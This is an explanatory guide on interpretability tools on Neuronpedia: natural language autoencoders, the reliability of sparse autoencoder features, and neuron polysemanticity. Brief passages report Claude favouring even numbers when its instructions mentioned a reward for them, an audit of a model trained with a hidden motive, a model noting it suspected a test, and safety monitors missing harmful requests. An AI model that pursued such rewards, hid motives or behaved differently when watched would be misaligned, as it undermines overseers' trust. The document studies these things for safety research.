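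*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia offers NLAs for Gemma-3-27B-IT and Llama 3.3 70B, each reading a single layer. Visitors can chat with the model and get an explanation for any token. They can also edit the model's reply, for example from "cat" to "dog", and see how the explanation changes. The announcement highlights the term "confabulation" and warns that explanations can be wrong.

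Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs partly by steering. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's explanation already included "rabbit", the word Claude later used as its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the two resulting activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, though some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

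The edited explanation in this test contains "mouse", so the steering might simply make Claude more likely to say that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers brought a penalty, Claude gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered in a random direction. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something Claude was using, although the original behavior was fragile and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

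NLAs have also helped researchers investigate models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

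Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more formal test, in which automated auditors had to find the hidden motive of a model the company had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one.

### The right activation, the wrong description

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how explanations go wrong. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the person's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but gives the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

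Lek and colleagues had a language model split explanations into separate claims and check each one against the source text. For the two NLAs on Neuronpedia, about 76% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The explanations were still informative, since a language model given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 98% of the time.

An explanation can be useful but mostly false because training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. If the input text is about a Korean dynasty, an explanation that names the wrong king still points the reconstructor toward Korean history. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation.

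The verbalizer can also add information that isn't in the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raised this problem for earlier methods of the same kind, and Lek and colleagues cite it as evidence that the problem occurs. Suppose an activation contains only "Dallas". The verbalizer is a copy of a model that has learned where Dallas is, so it could easily write "a city in Texas". A student who wanted to know whether the original model had got as far as Texas would then wrongly conclude that it had.

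The explanation may also add little to what the text already shows. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* cites a result in which a language model wrote a description from the text alone, without seeing the activation, and the reconstruction from that description was about as good.

Lek and colleagues arrived at the 76% figure by checking the claims against the text, not the model's internal state. A claim such as "the user is probably a Russian speaker" might have no support in the text yet correctly report what the model had inferred. Researchers can't easily count such cases because nobody has a verified record of the model's internal state to check against.

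It isn't clear whether more training reduces false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as the reconstructions improved. Their own version, which rewards the verbalizer differently, limited the increase but didn't eliminate the problem.

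NLAs also miss things. In one safety test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations for nearby tokens didn't mention the suspicion. As with the Jacobian lens, a concept missing from the readout isn't evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes, since claims about the general subject are true more often than names, quotations and other details. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. A class can add another check, in which one student writes a short text and collects the NLA's explanations for its last few tokens, while another reads only the text and guesses what the model might be representing. Any claim the second student also guessed could have come from the text alone. The remaining claims are more interesting, but most will probably be false, so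 the class should look for a way to test them, such as changing the text or steering the model.

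## Are sparse autoencoder features as clean as they look?

A feature page displays only the feature's strongest responses, so it can look very convincing even when the feature isn't clean.

"Clean" can mean several things. A perfectly clean "homework" feature would fire on every mention of homework and on nothing else. It would reappear if researchers retrained the SAE. The model would use it, and an SAE with random parts wouldn't produce a feature as good. Real features often fall short of at least one of these standards, and a high label score doesn't guarantee any of them.

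### Does it fire only on the concept?

The usual evidence that a feature is clean is its label score, which measures how well the label predicts when the feature fires. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 features from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and had GPT-4o mini predict from each label whether the feature would fire on a text. The predictions were right 90% of the time, but half of the texts were random ones on which the feature did not fire. As with the "stop" example, random texts are rarely similar enough to the labelled concept to show whether the feature also fires on related things.

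Labels can make a feature look cleaner than it is. Liu and Deng cite a 2025 paper by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, as evidence that automatic labels are often superficial and oversimplified. If a feature fires on both homework and web code but its label mentions only homework, a reader may never think to test it on code.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, cite evidence that many features are polysemantic or of low quality, and doubt the value of displaying a whole dictionary at once. Their explorer, which uses Neuronpedia's data, starts from a list of concepts and retrieves features whose labels are close in meaning to those concepts. This reduces clutter but makes the results depend on the labels. For instance, a search for "fox" kept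 returning features about Fox News.

### Does it fire every time?

Sensitivity is easier to measure. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts similar to a feature's own examples, then checked how often the feature fired on them. They applied this method to a dictionary of about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (under 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

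These figures describe the easier part of the dictionary. The researchers started with 10,000 features, then dropped those for which they couldn't find 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. That left 2,061 features. The study therefore doesn't show how reliable the rarer features are, or the ones that need a long passage to fire.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. A visitor who chooses the biggest dictionary hoping for the most precise features may get features that miss more of the texts they seem to describe.

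### Absorption and splitting

Some misses follow a pattern that researchers call absorption, in which a narrower feature fires in place of a broader one. Suppose an SAE has one feature for math and another for algebra. Algebra is a kind of math, so the "math" feature should fire on it too, but it may stay at zero whenever the "algebra" feature fires.

The sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" doesn't fire on a text because a more specific one such as "algebra" does. In a simple example, the direction (1, 0) stands for math in general and (0, 1) for whatever sets algebra apart, so a text about algebra has the activation (1, 1). If the SAE has one feature for each direction, both must have a value of 1, and the penalty, which is the sum of the feature values when λ is 1, is 2. If the "algebra" feature instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71),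 it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is only 1.41, so training favors this second version.

The page for that "math" feature would look flawless, since geometry and arithmetic could easily fill the top examples. To find the gap, a student has to list the branches of math and test sentences from each in the text box. If the feature fires on every branch except algebra, absorption is a likely explanation, and Neuronpedia's search tool can show which feature fires on the algebra sentences instead. Misses scattered across all the branches would suggest that the feature is unreliable.

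*A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, studies the first letter of a word, a concept that is easier to check than math. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, that used one or more features of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs to tell whether a word began with a given letter. For L, a probe with two features did much better than a probe with one, so the SAE had split "begins with L" between at least two features. For N, the second feature made little difference.

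Splitting is the milder problem because the split features can still cover the whole concept together. The researchers identified these features first so that they wouldn't count ordinary splitting as absorption. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allow fewer active features per token.

A concept that splits differently in each dictionary, like the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, has no single correct feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that features vary with dictionary size, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites it on this point. For browsing, this may be no worse than having maps at different scales, but it matters more when someone counts features and reports how many concepts a model has.

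More training data doesn't seem to cure absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with matching SAEs trained on 500 million, and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption. This makes sense if the penalty causes absorption, since more data doesn't change the penalty.

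Changing the SAE's design is more promising, but it hasn't solved everything. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features, so that the smaller groups have to give a usable reconstruction by themselves. This should protect broad features from narrower ones, but Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs also lost sensitivity as they grew.

### Would the same feature appear again?

SAE training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn substantially different features. Each feature page on Neuronpedia shows a feature from a single training run.

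Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to measure how often individual features reappear. The SAEs received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their starting values. A feature counted as reappearing if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows the two directions to differ by up to 46 degrees. About 52% of the features were "stable", meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were "unstable" and reappeared in 5% or fewer.

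These results are for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the others to zero. The proportions depend a good deal on the design:

| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
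| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature, reconstructs the activations as well as TopK here and has a third as many unstable features. The ReLU design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. Tian and colleagues also found that ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity of any design on Gemma-2-2B.

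Longer training helped, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, ten times the study's usual amount.

Most of the unstable features seem to be minor. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Their labels tended to describe pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features but only 11% of those for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their firing less often.

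An unstable feature may still reflect real structure in the activations. Suppose the activations on some topic all lie in one plane. Many sets of directions can describe that plane, and each training run may settle on a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features from one run occupied much the same region of the activation space as those from another, although few matched individually.

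They reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about one time in four. This shows that a shared plane can make features unstable, though not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model. If it does explain the unstable features for a given topic, a student would learn more from a group of similar features than from any one of them.

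Ghosh and colleagues tested a different kind of reproducibility, using the SAEs described above that were trained on less data. They paired each feature with a counterpart in the 500-million-token SAE, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both methods chose the same counterpart and both similarities exceeded 0.7.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same counterpart | ReLU: shared |
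|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens. The figures are for Gemma-2-2B. Even with 5 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the individual features are the same.

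A feature's counterpart can be a poor match. One feature whose label described medical topics, especially cancer, was paired with a feature for mathematical expressions and code, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both labels described comparative words such as those followed by "than".

In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature had the same number in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). That would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same random values. If the seeds had differed as well as the amounts of data, the agreement might have been even lower.

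Researchers have begun to train SAEs for stability. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tries to do this by constraining the SAE's weights, and uses a strict matching rule like the one above. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief extra training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The method requires several training runs to make one dictionary, which is a serious drawback for the largest models.

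### Could it be luck?

Someone who looks through thousands of features for one that responds to positive film reviews will probably find a few that seem to fit by chance. Enkhbayar tried to measure this with knockoffs, which statisticians developed for similar problems. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that correlates with the other features as the original does, but any link between it and a review's sentiment is accidental.

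Enkhbayar took an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and made knockoffs of its 512 most active features. A classifier then learned to tell positive from negative film reviews using the features and the knockoffs together. Each feature's score was

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature is unrelated to the reviews, its score W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores can be used to estimate how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar aimed for no more than 10% false finds and selected 129 features with a cutoff of 0.158. At most 11 features could therefore have scored below −0.158, because the estimated share of false finds is (1 + 11)/129, or about 0.093, with 11 such features and just over 0.1 with 12.

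Enkhbayar asks which features are "real" and describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't support that description, because a good feature for football scores should fail a test about film reviews. The guarantee is also approximate, because the method modeled the features with bell curves, and SAE features are usually zero. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who searches a dictionary for a particular concept and treats the best match as a discovery.

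Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features in artificial data where those features are known. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

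In a more realistic version of the test, some directions were far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Real activations may be easier or harder to take apart than these, but the test shows a good reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has found the underlying directions.

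Nobody has a list of the correct features for real activations. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at identifying a concept (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
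| Score for editing one fact without changing others (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The middle row is the most relevant to someone using an explorer's search tool. An SAE with random directions had 73,728 features, and the best of them could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, as well as the best feature of a trained SAE. The best match can look meaningful just because there are so many candidates.

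The results in the other two rows are more favorable to SAEs, since full training clearly helped. The paper's main claim, that SAEs with random parts match trained ones, is based largely on a third version, in which each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version explained 79% of the variance, and its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

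This version is less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can point that component in any perpendicular direction. Training could also adjust the encoder freely. Korznikov and colleagues say that they are criticizing how the field evaluates SAEs, and that their results are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

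### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language models rather than the SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The resulting models couldn't predict text at all, but in the largest one, labels for the SAE features scored about as well as labels for features of the trained model.

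There are several good objections to concluding from this that feature pages are an illusion. A random model still receives real text and turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "the" or "Paris" in it, and the label will be correct. Heap and colleagues checked this with a control in which a word got new random numbers every time it appeared. Label scores fell to roughly the level of guessing.

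The features also differed in ways that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features from later layers tended to fire on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Features of the random models mostly fired on only one or a few tokens, regardless of layer. A label such as "the word 'Paris'" is easy to verify, so a set of very simple features can get excellent scores.

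The size and type of model matter too. In the smallest Pythia model, the random versions scored noticeably worse. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the scores differed between random and trained one-layer models, and in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They conclude only that a high average label score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned, although it may well have.

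Stability across training runs may distinguish trained models from randomized ones better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomized GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, while many of the labels still scored well. Someone who saw only the feature pages could have missed a difference that comparing several training runs would have revealed.

### Does the model use it?

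A feature can be reliable and reproducible but have little effect on what the model does. Anthropic studied two "green" features, and only one mattered when the model answered a question about grass. The most direct way to test a feature's effect is to remove it while the model runs.

Liu and Deng's experiments suggest that some features matter in ways that their pages don't show. They used the weights alone to pick out features that seemed likely to guide attention, either by affecting what a token attends to or by making a token more likely to be attended to. They then removed each feature and measured how much the attention it was supposed to guide changed. For features that affect what a token attends to, the change was typically at least 43 times as large as for a comparison feature. For features that draw attention to a token, it was 9 to 37 times as large.

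Practical usefulness is a harder standard. In 2025, Kramár and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a post titled "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". Downstream tasks are practical jobs that SAEs might help with, as opposed to measures of the SAE itself. The post mattered because DeepMind had also produced Gemma Scope, the source of many of Neuronpedia's features.

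On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change of direction. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and toward problems whose solutions it could test. It now advised researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and to develop more complicated ones only when those fail. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a way to have more impact on the safety of today's models.

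The blogger yogesh disagreed in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, arguing that researchers have to choose between understanding the model and improving a score. They may learn little about how the model works from a method that does well on a test task.

The change also wasn't a complete break with SAEs, since Google DeepMind released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 in the same year. A tool can do worse than simpler methods at a specific job and still be good for exploring. Tian and colleagues list such uses, including searching through training data and finding unexpected information in a model's activations. Researchers doing this work can check a feature and discard it if it turns out to be wrong, but a safety monitor has to be right the first time. If it relied on one "harmful request" feature that missed 14% of cases, about the average for the million-feature dictionaries, about one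 harmful request in seven would get through.

Most people who open Neuronpedia are closer to exploring a model than to monitoring one. Their main risk is finding a lead and not testing it. Google DeepMind makes a similar point about curiosity-driven research, and recommends setting a time limit and using a concrete task to check the findings.

### What a feature page can't show

Readers can see signs of some of these problems on the page and investigate others with Neuronpedia's tools. A few need experiments that readers can't run in a browser.

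| Problem | Possible sign on the page | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on unrelated things | Conflicting labels, a very high density, mixed promoted tokens | Type in texts that don't fit the label |
| Misses some cases | None | Type in new examples |
| Absorption | Narrower versions of the concept among the similar features | Test each subtopic separately |
| Doesn't come back after retraining | A label about word fragments or punctuation | Train more SAEs |
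| No better than a random SAE | None | Train SAEs with random parts |
| Little effect on the model | None that is reliable | Suppress it on a prompt where it is active |

In the GPT-2 dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues studied, GPT-5 could tell from a feature's label alone, with 88% accuracy, whether the feature was stable across runs. But the test left out the many features that appeared in some runs and not in others, and responding to commas is not enough reason to dismiss a feature.

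Maps of features also distort some distances, because each feature is a direction with thousands of numbers and the screen has only two dimensions. Yan and colleagues found two features about music albums that were nearest neighbors in the model, but the map misrepresented how close they were. A student who sees two dots side by side should open both pages and compare the features' cosine similarity before deciding that they are related.

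If Neuronpedia hosts more than one dictionary for the same layer of a model, a class can get a rough idea of how much the features depend on the dictionary. Students enter the same sentence in each and compare the features that respond most strongly. If a small dictionary returns "math" and a large one returns only "algebra", they have probably found splitting or absorption. If the two dictionaries return features with nothing in common, students have good reason to distrust both sets of labels until they test them on more sentences.

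## Are neurons as messy as learners are told?

Beginners usually learn about SAEs as the solution to a problem with neurons. Anthropic's explainer on Claude's features teaches that each concept is spread over many neurons and that each neuron helps to represent many concepts. *J-Space*, a 2026 explainer, also says that one neuron may take part in several seemingly unrelated computations. Researchers held much the same view. As late as August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) listed the polysemanticity of neurons as one of two main obstacles to reading a model's weights directly.

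That autumn, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that this lesson is largely wrong for modern language models. Their evidence is good, but most of it concerns the neurons' strongest activations.

### Where the lesson came from

Two projects from 2023 produced the best-known numbers. In "Towards Monosemanticity", Anthropic studied a small one-layer language model and scored its neurons on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, which Cammarata says means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One neuron in this model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

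The other project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, used a language model to explain neurons and scored the explanations by simulation. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most lenient measure.

Neither result shows that the remaining neurons are meaningless. A score of 0 means that a person looked at a display and found no pattern. This can happen because the neuron responds to a mixture of things or because the display left out something important. A low simulation score can also come from a bad explanation of an orderly neuron.

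Learners also tend to confuse polysemanticity with superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemanticity. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one as the activations (0.6, 0.8) and the other as (0.8, −0.6). The two directions are at right angles and there are enough neurons for both concepts, so this isn't superposition. But both neurons respond to both concepts, so someone who studied either neuron alone would call it polysemantic.

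### Ninety percent of what?

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata withdraws some of the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image model InceptionV1 in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

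Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the retrained layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, the neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

Language models are harder to check. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, though they often have minor, closely related ones too. About 7% have two related functions, and the remaining 2% to 4% are still unexplained.

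A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Many recent language models compute each activation from two weighted sums of the same input, g and u:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so g works like a gate. When g is 4, the gate is open, and the activation is about 12 if u is 3 and about −12 if u is −3. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation, so positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions.

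They also tend to respond to different inputs. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to g × u, which equals

¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

A strong positive activation therefore needs a large u + g, and a strong negative one needs a very negative u − g. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the input directions for these two sums are nearly at right angles, and so treats each neuron as two features. If one pole responds to cooking and the other to tennis, each pole has a single meaning under Cammarata's method. A rater who saw all the texts in one list would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

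The 90% also depends on how many weak activations the judge includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. The judge also has to decide what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two. Cammarata thinks the exact figure matters little and kept it in the essay because early readers wanted a rough number.

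Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final list looks arbitrary to anyone who hasn't seen the steps. But people can find a connection between almost any two topics if they look hard enough, so this explanation needs a strict test, such as having judges sort texts into groups without knowing which ones came from the same neuron.

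### The Titanic neuron

One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds to the *Titanic*. It responds more weakly to related subjects, including stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. An analysis tool also reported "unrelated jobs" for the neuron, but when Cammarata's team looked at these more closely, they found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text as context.

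Because a language model has to predict the next token, some of its neurons activate before a particular word appears. For example, one neuron might activate at the end of both "After a day of fishing we tied up the" and "Everyone who lost money was in the same", two invented sentences that stop just before "boat". A tool that uses only the preceding text finds fishing in one and money in the other, and reports two unrelated roles for the neuron. A tool that also uses the next word finds "boat" in both.

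Shone and Dunlap found a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and both times it makes the model more likely to output "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The neuron's automatic description, which covers only when it activates, doesn't mention the name. Both activations are negative, so a page that showed only positive activations would also leave this out.

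Both cases are a reason to check the promoted tokens and the word after each peak before calling a neuron a mixture. However, the "John" neuron is clean only in its effect, so a reader couldn't tell from this neuron alone whether a model was dealing with hacking or with the Bible.

### How few neurons does a model need?

Goodfire's November paper tests the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. For example, a rise of that size from 2.0 to 2.058 would lower the probability that the model typically gives the correct token by about 6%.

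This average could hide greater damage on unusual text. The result also shows only that the model needs few neurons at a time, and those neurons could still be impossible to understand.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that Goodfire left one part of the model alone, a shared expert that processes every token. If its neurons are included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same loss, so the model is still fairly sparse.

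The same post tests 23 open models and finds that larger ones need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if each neuron's page is clear, 286,000 pages are too many for anyone to read to explain one token.

The router may also make experts' neurons look more selective, because it sends each expert only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The post doesn't include this test for the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

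### Can a short description predict a neuron?

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive that neuron and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Goodfire accepts that some neurons are truly polysemantic. The researchers treated the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as a secondary question, so a neuron with one mode could still fire on texts that look unrelated to a reader.

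AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made it fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as it was for SAE labels. A passage about skiing in Utah would be a better test of the Colorado neuron's description.

In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with ones predicted from its description. Suppose switching the neuron off does 100 units of damage to the model's predictions, and the best possible replacement would repair 80. The descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which in this example is about 58 units. This test shows that the description captures how strongly the neuron fires from token to token, as well as its subject. But it covers only strong activations, roughly the top 3% and, for the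 negative pole, the bottom 3%, where Goodfire says most of a neuron's influence lies.

The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the agents had found something that activates those neurons, although other things might activate them too.

Ordinary neurons did much worse in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which describes a model built to use few neurons at a time. GPT-4o mini described 100 of the sparse model's neurons from their top texts, then used each description to sort 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, 43% better than for a standard model with the same loss, so the standard model's neurons must have scored about 61%, when guessing would give 50%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the model, the describer and the choice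 of texts all differ from Goodfire's, but they show that ordinary neurons can still score poorly in a different setup.

### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to turn what each neuron adds to the residual stream into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

The 99% of neurons that pass this test aren't all monosemantic in the usual sense. The "John" neuron passes because it adds one concept, even though it fires on unrelated subjects. The result is also subject to the lens's limits, such as noisy readings in early layers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that noisy positions in the text can corrupt the averages behind the lens and described an improved version with a demo on Neuronpedia.

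Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so facts can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

In Shone and Dunlap's companion post, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. A class could therefore compare steering with a neuron, which needs no extra training, to steering with an SAE feature.

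### Do the dictionaries still have a use?

The first signs that neurons might be enough for some purposes came before the autumn. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through MLP neurons about as compactly as through SAE features.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with similar weights and activations. In the later layers of the 13 transcoders it examines, these copies account for around half of all feature activations. They also make up many of the features that reappear when researchers retrain a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were copies of neurons. In one with a million features, 10,500 of 22,000 were, so a large transcoder also learns many recurring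 features that don't match any one neuron.

The paper compares Gemma 3 4B's neurons with transcoder features by measuring how well a judge can tell one unit's texts from another's. Neurons did about as well as features on the texts that activated them most strongly, but clearly worse on texts from the whole range of activations. Someone who browses only the top texts will miss this difference.

Neurons also did poorly on specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly. For neurons, the figure was close to zero, although it reached 20.1% in a newer mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons. A transcoder is the better place for a student to start looking for a fixed expression.

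Even if neurons were perfectly clean, SAEs would still be needed in other parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and overlap in both places would create too much noise. If this is right, we can infer little from the neuron results about the many SAEs on Neuronpedia that read the residual stream.

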